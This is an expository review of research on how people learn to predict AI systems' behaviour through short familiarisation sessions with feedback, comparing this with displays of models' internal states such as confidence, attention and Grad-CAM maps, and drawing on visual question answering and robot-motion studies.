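# Teaching people to predict an AI system through short familiarisation sessions

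## What is a mental model of an AI system, and how can its accuracy be tested?

A mental model of an AI system is a person's picture of how the system behaves, which they use to predict what it will do. Anyone who uses a system for a while forms one, accurate or not. It matters most when the person cannot directly check the output. For example, a blind person may photograph a medicine bottle, ask an application what dose the label gives, and get the reply "100 mg". They must then decide whether to act on that or look for someone who can read the label.

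Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, gave 20 blind and low-vision people an application that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and collected their diary entries for two weeks. Participants rated its output 3.76 out of 5 for trustworthiness, though it answered 22.2% of their requests wrongly. Its opening descriptions of a photograph were nearly always accurate (2.9 on average on a 3-point scale), but when people asked follow-up questions about text or graphics, 34.6% of the responses contained something false. Some of these errors confused one medication dose with another, such as 100 mg with 200 mg. A user who had noticed this pattern would rely on the description but double-check the dose, and the average trust rating does not show whether any participant had noticed it.

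*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) describes how blind users learn which mistakes a tool tends to make, then retake a photograph from another angle or run it through a second application to see whether the answers agree. Blind users also sometimes credit AI tools with too much authority, according to research reviewed in *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026).

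### Knowing how a system works and knowing what it will do

Researchers in human-computer interaction borrowed the idea of a mental model from cognitive psychology to describe the picture of a computing system that people build through use, starting from what they already know and expect. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of people's mental models of AI systems. The classic distinction in this literature is between a functional model (how the system behaves) and a structural one (how it works inside). A person can have either without the other. An engineer may know a neural network's architecture but be unable to predict its answer about a particular photograph, while a regular user may know that it nearly always answers "white" to questions about colour without knowing why.

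*It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) took up the functional side under the name "theory of AI's mind". In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others and to recognise that these may differ from one's own. Computer scientists had put much effort into machines that model people, and the paper argued that people should also learn to model the machine, with its strengths, weaknesses and quirks. It explicitly did not ask lay people to understand the internal workings. Structural knowledge may still be useful. Older research on ordinary devices and software found that understanding the mechanism can improve people's performance and help them retain what they learn, but whether the same holds for a large neural network has to be tested.

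One way to improve someone's predictions of a system is a familiarisation phase, a short session before the real task in which the person sees how the system behaves. It usually includes instant feedback, which means the person sees what the system did right after making each prediction. Another way is to show the person the model's internal states, which are quantities inside it such as its confidence in an answer, its attention (the weight it gives to different parts of the image or question) or its activations (the numbers its units pass to one another). "Explanation" is a broader term for any display or text offered as the reason for an output, whether or not it comes from internal states. The 2017 paper tested familiarisation with instant feedback, first on its own and then with internal states added, on a model for visual question answering, the task of answering free-form questions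 about pictures.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) defines a mental model formally. A person sees an input *x*, the model's output and an explanation, and forms a mapping *h* from possible inputs to expected outputs. For a new input *x′*, *h(x′)* is the output the person expects, or ⊥ if the person cannot tell. On this definition, a mental model is accurate to the extent that *h(x′)* matches the system's actual output for *x′*. The person does not need to know how the system produces that output.

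### The prediction tests

Researchers have no standard way to identify a person's mental model. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a workshop proposal for a conference on intelligent user interfaces, sort current methods into four families. Researchers interview people or ask them open-text questions; have them think aloud or teach someone else how the system works; have them draw the system or sort cards; or collect structured judgments, including comprehension scales and prediction tests. Each family makes its own assumptions about what a mental model is, so the results are hard to compare. The review of 88 studies found that the type of system and the habits of a research community influence the choice of method more than theory does. An interview can turn up a misconception that nobody thought to test for, but measuring a mental model's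 accuracy requires comparing the person's predictions with what the system did.

In failure prediction, the person guesses whether the system will answer a given case correctly. Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed people a photograph and a question but hid the model's answer, since a sighted person could otherwise check it against the picture. Output prediction is stricter, because the person must guess the exact answer from the 1,000 the model could give. Someone may foresee that a model will miscount a crowd without foreseeing the number it will give. Output prediction also works when no answer is correct, such as when the question is about the colour of an umbrella and the photograph doesn't contain one. The model answers anyway, and a person who knows how it tends to answer may guess its response. The 2017 paper suggests that people who are good at output prediction could probably also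 reason backwards from the model's answer to what the photograph contains. The blind user needs this skill, but the experiments did not measure it.

Exact matching doesn't work for free-text answers, because nobody can list every summary a model might write of a news article. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen et al., 2025) therefore splits what a person would expect into small units of information and checks whether the model's output contains them.

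In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input and the model's output for it, then predicts the output for a changed version of the input. Hase and Bansal (2020) used this test in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, where one of the models classified film reviews as positive or negative. It rated a review of "a bittersweet film" as positive, but switched to negative when "bittersweet" became "teary" and some later words changed. Even when given explanations, people predicted the switch in only 7 of 13 responses. Hase and Bansal contrast this test with forward simulation, in which the person predicts the model's output for an input without first seeing its output for an earlier version of that input.

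Tests with people are slow and expensive, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes that researchers have begun to use language models in place of human participants. This is risky if the aim is to learn about people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave the same yes/no test to people and to a language model, and the model's predictions matched the human ones only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

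In some tests, people judge how well a system handles different kinds of task instead of predicting single cases. In *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*, Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2020) had people watch a visual question answering system in blocks of four questions, one each about an action, an attribute, an object and a count. After every block, people ranked the four by how well the system seemed to have understood them, and the researchers correlated these rankings with the system's actual accuracy. One system's accuracy ranged from 88% on actions to 60% on counting. A user who ranked that system perfectly would know to be wary of its counts, but couldn't tell the wrong ones from the majority that were right.

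An agent is a system that carries out a series of actions, so the natural way to test someone's mental model of it is to stop it partway and ask them what it will do next. Sanchez and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Anderson, Dodge and colleagues as an example of structured judgments. The study examined lay people's mental models of an agent trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward. The stakes of such predictions have grown. For example, programmers often keep a list of files that their version-control software should ignore, and a user who wrongly believes that a coding agent cannot read those files may send passwords to an outside company.

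### What a score has to beat

A raw prediction score means little unless we know what a person with no mental model of the system could have scored. Suppose a system is right on 60 of 100 cases. Someone who predicts "correct" every time scores 60%. Someone who judges each case individually, and recognises 48 of the 60 successes and 16 of the 40 failures, scores 64%, only four points more.

Class-balanced accuracy gives successes and failures equal weight. It is the average of the share of successes the person recognised and the share of failures they recognised. For the careful person, that is the average of 80% and 40%, or 60%.

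| | Successes recognised (of 60) | Failures recognised (of 40) | Plain accuracy | Class-balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "correct" | 60 | 0 | 60% | 50% |
| Looks at each case | 48 | 16 | 64% | 60% |

Any constant guess scores 50% on the balanced measure, so the careful person's 60% shows some ability to tell successes from failures. The balanced measure also makes the difference easier to detect. With 100 cases, the standard error of either score is just under 5 points, so the gap between 64% and 60% could easily be luck, while the gap between 60% and 50% is about two standard errors.

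Real data show the same effect. Chandrasekaran and colleagues first tested people who had never seen their model at work. These people predicted its success or failure correctly 59.88% of the time, less than the 61.52% they would have scored by always saying "correct". On the balanced measure they scored 54.24%, a little better than chance. They said "correct" in 75.46% of cases, and these figures imply that they recognised about 79% of the model's successes but only about 30% of its failures. The failures matter most to the person with the medicine bottle. Plain accuracy also becomes less informative as systems improve. If a system is right on 95 cases in 100, a person can score 95% without spotting a single error.

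Output prediction has higher baselines than its 1,000 options suggest. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which people saw one of seven questions paired with many different photographs. The model's most common answer overall was "no", and a person who always guessed "no" would have scored 13.4%. Guessing the most common answer to each question ("dog" for the kind of animal, "kitchen" for the room) would have scored 31.43%. Anyone with a list of those seven answers could do this without looking at the pictures. So a person who scores 25% knows something about the model's usual answers but less than the list contains, and only a score above 31.43% is evidence of having learned how the answers vary with the image. In failure prediction on the same seven questions, always saying "correct" scored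 58.29%.

People who can do the task themselves can take another shortcut, which is to work out the right answer and assume the system will get it too. The film review model in Hase and Bansal's study was right about 81% of the time, so on an ordinary sample a person who judged the reviews well and ignored the model could have scored about 81%. Hase and Bansal prevented this by choosing test cases on which the model was right only half the time. In the counterfactual test, they also chose cases so that the changed input got the same output as the original half the time, so always guessing "same as before" would not work either. They also made people predict every case. If people could skip unclear cases, an explanation that applied to only a few inputs would look better than it was.

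### Trust and the feeling of understanding

Asking people how much they trust a system, or how well they think they understand it, does not measure the accuracy of their mental model. A person can trust a system a great deal, or hardly at all, without knowing which of its answers are wrong. Such ratings are much easier to collect than a test of accuracy, though, and may well be relevant to whether people keep using the system.

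In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) tested whether written explanations improve people's mental models of AI systems. They gave image question answering systems some pictures in greyscale, showed 160 participants the same pictures in colour, and asked them to rate what the systems could do. They picked items that the systems got right in colour and wrong in greyscale. Half the participants saw only the answers, and the other half also saw a written explanation for each one. If the explanations had improved people's mental models, the second group should have noticed that something was wrong with the systems' handling of colour. Instead, the explanations generally raised people's ratings of the systems' competence, whether or not the systems were working properly.

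People's confidence in their predictions can also diverge from their accuracy. Hong and Roth asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered questions, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Hase and Bansal had people rate on a 7-point scale how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output, and found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with more accurate predictions. For the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so Hase and Bansal acknowledge that a modest link is possible.

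People overestimate how well they understand things, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) lists this illusion among the known limits on what explanations achieve. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes an experiment in which people consistently lowered their ratings of their own understanding once they had to apply it.

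Self-reports of understanding can be accurate. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people tested best on the stated content of the kinds of explanation they called easy to understand. But the test covered only that content. The larger concern in the paper is that people also read into a clear explanation things it leaves unspecified, and a prediction about a new case may depend on those things.

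## Does brief exposure to a model's answers help people predict it?

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested this with a visual question answering model that Lu and colleagues had published in 2016. The model was trained on 248,349 pairs of questions and photographs, and it answered each new question by choosing from the 1,000 most frequent answers in that training data. It got 62.2% of questions right on the field's standard test, the best result for a model when it came out. People got 83.3% right. Newer models have long since replaced this model, and current systems write free text instead of choosing from a list.

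The model's answers followed patterns that people could learn. These patterns were stable because the same photograph and question always produced the same answer. When a question was about the colour of a small object, such as a soda can, the model often answered with the dominant colour of the whole photograph. When the researchers asked about the colour of the grass in photographs without grass, it answered "blue" for a group of pictures that were mainly blue. For a banana, it often answered "yellow" regardless of the photograph. It tended to answer "yes" to yes/no questions and "white" to questions about colour because its training data was skewed towards those answers. It had no mechanism for counting and often answered "2" when asked how many objects there were. In 49% of cases, it seemed to settle on an answer after only half of the question.

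Knowing these general habits doesn't guarantee a good guess about a particular question. The model's most common answer was "1" to "How many people are there?" and "black" to "What color is the umbrella?" If someone knew only that it tended to answer "2" and "white", their first guesses would have been wrong on both.

### Predictions without any exposure

The researchers first tested people who had never seen the model answer a question and knew only that it was an AI trained to answer questions about images. These people were recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For failure prediction, 88 workers judged 1,000 pairs, each made up of a question and a photograph. The model's answer counted as correct if at least 3 of 10 people had given the same one. The workers predicted success too often and scored only 54.24% on the class-balanced measure. They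 often expected the model to get numbers right, although counting was one of its weaknesses.

Another 173 workers tried output prediction, also on 1,000 pairs. In 300 of these, the researchers had matched the photograph with a random question, which might be about people who weren't in the photograph. The workers guessed the model's exact answer 24.81% of the time, while always guessing "yes" would have scored 15.79%. They could have done this well without knowing anything about the model, because it was often right and a person who just answered the question would often have matched it.

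### Fifty images with feedback

For the training study, Chandrasekaran and colleagues chose seven questions that each appeared more than 100 times in their data. The questions asked what kind of animal was shown, what time it was, what the people were doing, whether it was raining, what room was shown, how many people there were and what colour the umbrella was. They paired each question with 100 photographs and gave each worker only one question, with all 100 of its photographs, to make trends in the model's answers easier to spot.

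The first 50 photographs were the familiarisation phase, in which workers got feedback immediately after each prediction. In failure prediction, they learned only whether the model had been right, while in output prediction they saw the model's actual answer. They also saw a running score and could scroll back through earlier photographs. They then made predictions for the other 50 photographs without feedback. According to Chandrasekaran and colleagues, sessions took about 10 minutes for failure prediction and 24 for output prediction, and workers earned $3 plus an average bonus of 44 cents.

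A control group went through all 100 photographs without feedback, so practice with the task or the pictures can't explain the difference between the groups.

| | Without feedback | After 50 images with feedback | Best constant guess reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure prediction | 62.66% | 75.75% | 58.29% (always "correct") |
| Output prediction | 21.27% | 51.11% | 31.43% (the model's commonest answer to that question) |

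Failure prediction improved by 13.09 percentage points and output prediction by 29.84. Out of 50 test photographs, the average worker's correct failure predictions rose from about 31 to 38, and correct output predictions from about 11 to 26. Output prediction had more room for improvement, since an untrained person doesn't know which of the 1,000 answers the model is likely to give.

The feedback included a running score, which may have contributed by making workers try harder. But workers would not learn from effort alone that the model answers "daytime" when asked for the time.

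### What the trained workers had learned

The trained workers learned something about when the model's answer changes. If they had learned only its most common answer to their question, they would have predicted its answers correctly for about 16 of the 50 test photographs. They averaged 26, so they must have been right about at least ten of the photographs where it gave a different answer, which is more than a quarter of them.

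Part of the improvement came from learning the model's vocabulary. When asked for the time, the model gave periods of the day instead of clock times, and feedback quickly let people rule out most of the 1,000 options. Predictions had to match the model's wording exactly, and one worker complained about having to distinguish between different phrasings for night and day. A person who has learned the usual answers can do fairly well by picking the one that best fits the photograph.

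Learning the model's vocabulary probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, though. For output prediction, the researchers paired each question with random photographs, and earlier research had found that in about 79% of such pairs the question doesn't fit the photograph. If the question asks about the colour of an umbrella and the photograph has no umbrella, a person can't work out the true colour and assume the model will get it too. They need some rule about how the model behaves, such as that it names the main colour of the scene. A control group given only a list of the model's usual answers would have shown how much the vocabulary helped, but the experiment didn't include one.

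Workers learned different things from different questions. For "Is it raining?" the model mostly answered "no" whatever the picture showed, and workers' predictions improved a lot once they noticed this. For the number of people, workers could already guess the range of answers, and feedback taught them that the model relied on the rough layout of the scene instead of counting carefully. Some workers described rules like these in their comments. One who had been predicting failures on the umbrella question wrote that the model "just goes for the brightest color in the pic". Another thought, but wasn't sure, that the model recognised an animal if its face was visible.

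The nonsensical pairs also make the output prediction score harder to apply to everyday use, where people mostly ask about things in front of the camera. Failure prediction is closer to everyday use because someone had really asked each question about the photograph it was paired with.

The failure prediction result has a weaker baseline. Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared it with always saying "correct", but a worker who sees one question 50 times with feedback also learns whether the model usually gets that question right. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model's accuracy on the seven questions was 90%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 50%, 30% and 28%. Always saying "correct" would score 58.29% on average, as it did in the experiment. If the workers on the last two questions always said "wrong" instead, the average would rise to 70.29% without anyone distinguishing good answers from bad ones.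 On these figures, more than half of the 13-point gain could come from learning whether the model usually gets the question right.

Some evidence suggests that the true figure was lower. The researchers also trained a small neural network on about 81,000 cases to predict the model's failures from the question and the photograph. The network could have learned which questions the model tended to get wrong, but it scored only 65% on the test photographs, about 11 points below the trained workers. This evidence is indirect, because the network may have been poor at learning even that. Class-balanced scores for each question would be more convincing, but the papers give a balanced score only for people without exposure.

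### Why montages taught less

In a variant of the output prediction study, Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried to make the patterns more obvious. Fourteen new workers, two for each question, trained on montages of 4 to 16 photographs for which the model had given the same answer. They guessed the shared answer and then saw what it was. The test was the same as before, with one photograph at a time and no feedback.

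Workers who trained on montages did better during training than those who trained on single photographs, but worse at test, so judging the two methods by training scores would have favoured the worse one. The montage group guessed 68.7% of answers correctly during training, compared with 49.3% for the other group. At test they scored 41.6%, compared with 51.11%. This was still better than always giving the most common answer, so they had learned something.

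The researchers' explanation is that looking for what a group of pictures has in common interferes with learning what to look for in a single picture. A person shown twelve photographs can ignore the two or three confusing ones, but in the test they may see only a confusing one. The researchers concluded that it is better to train people on the task they will face later.

Montages may also leave out useful information. A montage needs at least four photographs with the same answer, so rare answers could not appear in training. A person who sees one montage for "no" and another for "yes" may not realise that "no" is much more common. Montages also don't pair similar pictures that got different answers, such as "noon" and "night", which might show where the model's answer changes. One worker noticed that pictures with food in them got "noon" or "morning", but wasn't sure they had ever understood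 the model. The experiment's results don't distinguish between these explanations.

### How much weight the result can bear

Two workers completed each combination of question, task and condition, so each average in the comparison of feedback with no feedback comes from 14 people. (The 2017 text gives 28 participants for this comparison, but the design it describes needs 56, and only 56 fits the paper's total of 415.) Each person's 50 test predictions are not independent, because someone who has misunderstood the model will repeat the same mistake.

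A rough calculation shows which differences could easily be luck. If the scores of people in the same condition typically differ from their average by 15 points, the standard error is about 4 points for the average of 14 people and about 5.7 points for the difference between two such averages. The gain in output prediction would then be more than five standard errors, which is very unlikely to be luck. The gain in failure prediction would be a little over two standard errors, and the disadvantage of montages would be less than two, so the montage result is suggestive. The 15 points are a guess, but a different figure would not change how the three results rank.

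Workers were also tested on the same question they had trained on, such as "What room is this?", minutes later and with photographs from the same pool. The study therefore shows that people can learn how a model answers one question, but not that 50 mixed examples would teach them to predict the model in general. Split across seven questions, 50 examples would have given them only about seven of each. Workers willing to do an unusually long task may also have been more patient than most users.

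*Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2021), a later study of a different visual question answering model, suggests that examples of the same question do help. People predicted whether the model would answer a question correctly for a new image. Some first saw its answers to that question for two other images, some saw two random questions and images, and some saw no extra examples. The study reports that the related examples improved people's mental models more than random ones or none.

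Chandrasekaran and colleagues also report results from two experts who did a shorter version of failure prediction without feedback. A visual question answering researcher scored 80%, while a computer vision researcher from outside that specialty scored 60%. This difference is what one would expect if experience with such models helps, but a comparison of two people is weak evidence.

### Familiarisation to robot motion

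In *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) studied whether people can learn to predict how a robot will move its arm. Participants watched videos of HERB, a two-armed robot, reaching for a bottle on a table. A program planned each movement by minimising a cost. If *ξ(t)* is the positions of the joints at time *t*, the cost was ∫‖*ξ′(t)*‖² d*t* plus a penalty for getting close to obstacles, which favours short, direct movements. To make the movements less natural, the researchers replaced the integral with ∫*ξ′(t)*ᵀ*Wξ′(t)* d*t*, where the weights in *W* penalised shoulder movement lightly and wrist movement heavily, the opposite of how people reach for things.

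In the familiarisation phase, people saw the robot reach for the bottle in 13 positions, starting with the simplest movements. They were told to learn how it moves, but they made no predictions, so they got no feedback on them. Before and after this phase, they took a test with six situations. For each, they imagined how the robot would move, watched three videos of possible movements, and picked the one that matched what they had expected, or none.

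For the natural movements, the accuracy of 25 people rose from 62% to 77%. For the unnatural ones, the accuracy of a new group of 24 rose from 34%, about chance with three videos to choose from, to 48%. Familiarisation helped in both cases, as it did with the visual question answering model, but people still predicted the unnatural movements less accurately than the natural ones. When the natural movement was one of the options, more people still chose it (48%) than chose the movement they had been watching (43%).

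The robot study gives less reason to expect that familiarisation helps people predict new situations. After familiarisation with the natural movements, people scored 84% on bottle positions they had already seen, but they didn't improve at all on positions left out of the training, which were at the edge of the table area. Chandrasekaran and colleagues had no equivalent of these edge positions.

More examples didn't help either. When Dragan and Srinivasa repeated the unnatural version with 21 and 29 training videos, accuracy with 29 was lower than with 13. They suggest that people who see many examples may stop remembering particular cases and form a less accurate general rule, though they don't rule out chance. The visual question answering study used 50 images throughout, so it can't show whether its workers had also reached a limit.

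Unlike Chandrasekaran and colleagues, Dragan and Srinivasa had no control group. The same people took the test twice, and the researchers acknowledge that the first test may have shown people what to look for and inflated the gain. Horter, Glassman and colleagues (2023), in *Varying How We Teach*, a close replication with another robot, avoided this problem by using separate groups and testing each person only once. The robot moved unnaturally, turning its wrist joint first and then the others in order. Almost all of the 18 people with no training expected the natural movement, and the group picked the right video only 2.0% of the time. The 19 people who had watched 14 examples picked the right video 52.4% of the time.

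Horter and colleagues' participants gained 50 points and Dragan and Srinivasa's gained 14, but their final scores were similar, at 52.4% and 48%. Most of the difference in gains comes from the starting scores. Horter and colleagues' participants began with a strong wrong expectation, and a few examples weakened it.

A third group of 21 people saw only seven bottle positions, but each time they saw the correct movement next to an incorrect one, with both labelled. They scored 70.2%. Their overall advantage over plain familiarisation was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08), but their advantage in new situations was (72.4% against 50.0%, *p* = 0.01). Part of the advantage may come from the test itself, because the program that produced the incorrect movements also supplied one of the wrong options in the test, so this group could recognise that option and rule it out.

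People can correct a wrong expectation even faster when there is only one thing to learn. *Do You See what I See?* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2020) describes an experiment in which a robot pointed to the container where it supposedly believed a ball was, after someone had moved the ball behind a curtain. For some participants, the robot could see through an opaque curtain, and for others, it couldn't see through a transparent one. The researchers tracked which arm participants looked at before the robot moved. These glances were correct 26% of the time on the first trial, 64% on the second, and around 70% from the third to the fifth.

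Most of the improvement therefore came from one observation. The samples were small, since only 20 to 26 of the 60 participants gave a usable glance on each trial. The ball, and so the robot's pointing, also switched sides every time, so participants could have learned to expect the alternation without concluding anything about the robot's eyesight.

### Watching and feedback

In the robot studies, Dragan and Srinivasa's participants improved by watching, so feedback may not matter. Chandrasekaran and colleagues couldn't test this because their control group never saw the model's answers. A group that watched the model answer 50 questions without making predictions would have shown whether guessing first helps.

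*Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (Gu, Croft and Kulić, 2024) is another study in which people only watched examples of the system's behaviour. Its 26 participants taught a simulated robot to find its way around a grid. In half of the conditions, after each round of teaching, they saw five examples of what the robot had learned, with successes and failures in proportion to how often each occurred. Gu and colleagues report that the examples helped people predict the robot's next action and its final destination, which was how they measured understanding. But the examples also made people better teachers, and their robots may have been easier to predict because they reached the goal more reliably.

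For a physical skill, watching or feeling the robot move may not be enough. In *Humans Need Augmented Feedback to Physically Track Non-Biological Robot Movements*, Edraki, Maurice and Sternad (2023) asked people to hold a robot's handle as it traced an ellipse, and to follow it while pushing against it as little as possible. Two groups practised for three days with feedback on a screen while the robot moved at speeds unlike those of a human hand, and 9 of their 14 members improved. In the matching groups without feedback, only 1 of 13 improved, after more than 1,400 ellipses. The groups without feedback also wore blindfolds, so the lack of feedback may not explain the whole difference. Following a handle is also a different skill from predicting an answer, so I would not read much into this result for question answering.

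Familiarisation can also make people too confident. Dragan and Srinivasa asked 16 people to stand as close to the real robot as they could while feeling sure its arm wouldn't hit them. After watching the training videos, they stood about 7 inches closer than before. On average they were very near the true safe distance, but 8 of the 16 were too close. The increase in people standing too close was only marginally significant, and people may have had trouble judging real distances from videos. The researchers still suggest that less predictable movement could sometimes be safer, because it keeps people further away.

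## Does seeing a model's internal states help more than seeing its behaviour?

In the experiments described so far, people learned about a system only from its behaviour. But a model also computes many numbers before it answers, and some of them might show when the answer is likely to be wrong. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore gave some of their workers one of three displays of the model's internal states and had them make the same predictions as the other groups.

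### How the displays work

One display showed the model's confidence. The model gives each of its 1,000 possible answers a score *s*, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1: *pᵢ* = exp(*sᵢ*) / Σ exp(*sⱼ*). Workers saw the five highest probabilities as a bar chart. The bars were unlabelled because labels would have given away the model's answer. One tall bar and four short ones suggest that the model is probably right, while five bars of similar height suggest that it may be wrong.

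Another display showed the model's attention. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Question-Image Co-Attention for Visual Question Answering*, built the model to give weights both to regions of the photograph and to words of the question. It first condenses the question into a list of numbers, then uses that list to weight the regions, and finally uses the weighted photograph to weight the words. Each weighting follows the same formula:

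*H* = tanh(*UX* + (*Vg*)1ᵀ), *a* = softmax(*w*ᵀ*H*), *x̂* = Σ *aᵢxᵢ*

Here *X* contains one list of numbers for each region (or word), and *g* is the list that guides the weighting. The model learns *U*, *V* and *w* in training. The result *aᵢ* is the share that region *i* contributes to the summary *x̂*, which the rest of the model uses. Workers saw these shares as colours over the photograph and the question, with a legend.

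The third was a heat map called Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*. The part of the network that processes images contains many filters, and each filter *k* produces a coarse grid *Aₖ* of how strongly it responds in different parts of the picture. Grad-CAM takes the score *y* of one answer and calculates how much it would change if each of the *Z* cells in the grid went up slightly. The average of these changes is the filter's importance:

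*αₖ* = (1/*Z*) Σ ∂*y*/∂*Aₖ*(*i*, *j*)

The heat map is max(0, Σ *αₖAₖ*), so it keeps only the regions that raise the answer's score. Workers saw the map for the answer the model was most confident in.

The model uses the attention weights to calculate its answer, while Grad-CAM works backwards from the finished answer. Both kinds of map show which parts of the photograph influenced the answer, but not what the model detected there. A map centred on an umbrella would look much the same whether the answer was "black" or "red".

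### Displays with and without feedback

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the displays in three arrangements:

- Workers saw a display throughout and got instant feedback in the familiarisation phase. The comparison group got feedback but no display.
- Workers got no feedback and saw a display only during the test. The comparison group got neither.
- Workers got feedback and a display in the familiarisation phase, but had no display during the test. This checked whether seeing internal states while learning gives people better intuitions to use later. The comparison group again got feedback alone.

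Chandrasekaran and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in any of these comparisons, for either failure prediction or output prediction. In the 2017 paper, workers who had both feedback and a display did slightly worse at output prediction than those who had only feedback. The researchers had tried the tasks themselves and found it easy to see patterns in the displays that weren't there. One worker complained that the model could focus on the right spot and still get the answer wrong.

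This is good evidence that seeing the model's behaviour helped people predict its outputs more than seeing its internal states did. Feedback raised scores by about 30 percentage points, and if the displays had helped even half as much, the effect would probably have been visible in groups of the same size. The comparison is less clear for failure prediction, where feedback added only 13 points.

The setup without feedback was also a hard test of the displays. Someone who sees that the model's top answer has a probability of 40% can't tell whether that is low for this model until they have seen how such cases turn out. Workers without feedback never saw the outcomes, so they couldn't check their interpretations of the bars and maps.

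### Whether the displays contained useful information

The displays may not have helped because they lacked the information people needed, or because people couldn't extract it. They may also have helped, but the groups were too small to show the gain.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues provide some evidence on the first of these, because they also trained simple classifiers to predict the model's failures from its internal states.

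| What the prediction used | Failure prediction accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always "correct") | 58.29% |
| Confidence in the top answer, with a single cut-off | 60% |
| The five highest probabilities | 61.43% |
| The question and the photograph | 65% |
| The question and the Grad-CAM map | 73.14% |
| All 1,000 probabilities | 81% |
| Workers with feedback and no display | 75.75% |

The five bars contained very little useful information. The percentages fit a test set of 350 cases, with 50 photographs for each of the seven questions. If so, the classifier that used the five highest probabilities got 215 cases right, while always saying "correct" got 204. That difference of 11 cases could easily be luck. If a network trained on tens of thousands of examples got so little from these five numbers, it isn't surprising that people got no measurable benefit.

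The full set of probabilities was much more useful, probably because it also identifies the answers. A classifier given all 1,000 probabilities can learn that the model is often wrong when it answers "2" and usually right when it answers "no". The workers couldn't learn this because their bars weren't labelled with answers. But a blind person using such a system hears the answer and could combine it with the confidence, so the experiment doesn't show that confidence would be useless to them.

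The Grad-CAM maps contained information about failures. A classifier given the map scored about 8 points higher than one given the photograph. However, workers who got feedback and no display did slightly better than the classifier given the map, so the map may have added little to what they could see for themselves, such as a tiny umbrella or a cluttered room.

People may also have been unable to extract the useful information in the displays. The classifiers trained on about 81,000 examples and the workers on 50, so a pattern that takes thousands of examples to learn would help only the classifiers. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give the machine results only to put the human scores in perspective. They report no classifier that used the attention maps and none that predicted the model's exact answers, so it is unclear how much the attention maps could have helped, or how much any of the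 displays could have helped people predict exact answers.

Another serious problem is the small size of the groups, with only 14 workers per display for each task in the 2017 design. If scores within a group typically differ from the average by 15 points, as in the earlier rough calculation, a display that added 5 points would have had about a one in seven chance of producing a significant result. Even a 10-point gain would more likely than not have gone undetected. An 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain would have required about 140 people in each group. The experiments therefore rule out very large benefits from the displays, but not modest ones.

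Hase and Bansal criticise the 2018 study for showing people the displays on the same cases they had to predict, because a display could have given away the output. That flaw would normally make displays look more helpful than they are, so it can't explain why they didn't help. The arrangement that removed the display before the test also avoided the problem.

### Using models in place of people

Much of the newer research no longer tests people, so the gap between what a classifier and a person can extract matters. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) scores explanations by training a second model, with the same architecture as the first, to predict the first model's outputs. The score is how much more accurate the second model becomes when it has the explanations. The paper justifies this by citing earlier evidence that such scores correlate with people's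 judgments of how useful an explanation is.

A high score shows that an explanation contains information, but a person with 50 examples may be unable to use it, as the results with Grad-CAM suggest. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* identifies another problem: a language model standing in for a person can make its prediction without using the explanation.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses counterfactual simulation to compare a language model's own written reasons with statements of how much each part of the input mattered. According to the review in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, written reasoning makes the model's outputs substantially easier to predict.

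### Ranking a system's strengths

Alipour and colleagues found a large benefit from attention maps in their ranking task. In this task, people judged how well a system handled actions, attributes, objects and counts. The study used two systems, with ten people in each group, and each person completed 25 blocks of four questions. All groups saw the system's top five answers, their probabilities and an overall confidence figure. The explanation groups also saw an attention map before the answers appeared.

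By the last few blocks, the correlations between people's rankings and each system's real accuracy were:

| | Answers and confidence | With attention maps as well |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler system | 0.757 | 0.805 |
| System with a language model and object detection | 0.611 | 0.921 |

The improvement was statistically significant for the second system (*p* = 3.7 × 10⁻⁸) but not for the simpler one (*p* = 0.07). The second system's *p*-value is surprisingly small for two groups of ten people. The test probably compared scores from successive blocks, which aren't independent because they come from the same people, so I would give more weight to the size of the difference than to the *p*-value.

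The benefit may have depended on the quality of the maps. The second system's maps tended to cover whole objects, while the simpler system's were more scattered. For counting questions, participants rated 17% of the simpler system's maps as unhelpful, compared with 7% of the second system's.

This result is consistent with the earlier one because the tasks were different. Alipour and colleagues' participants had already seen the system's answers, and they ranked four broad kinds of question instead of predicting what the system would do with a new photograph. A person could learn from the maps that the system usually finds the right people in questions about actions, but still be unable to tell which action questions it gets wrong.

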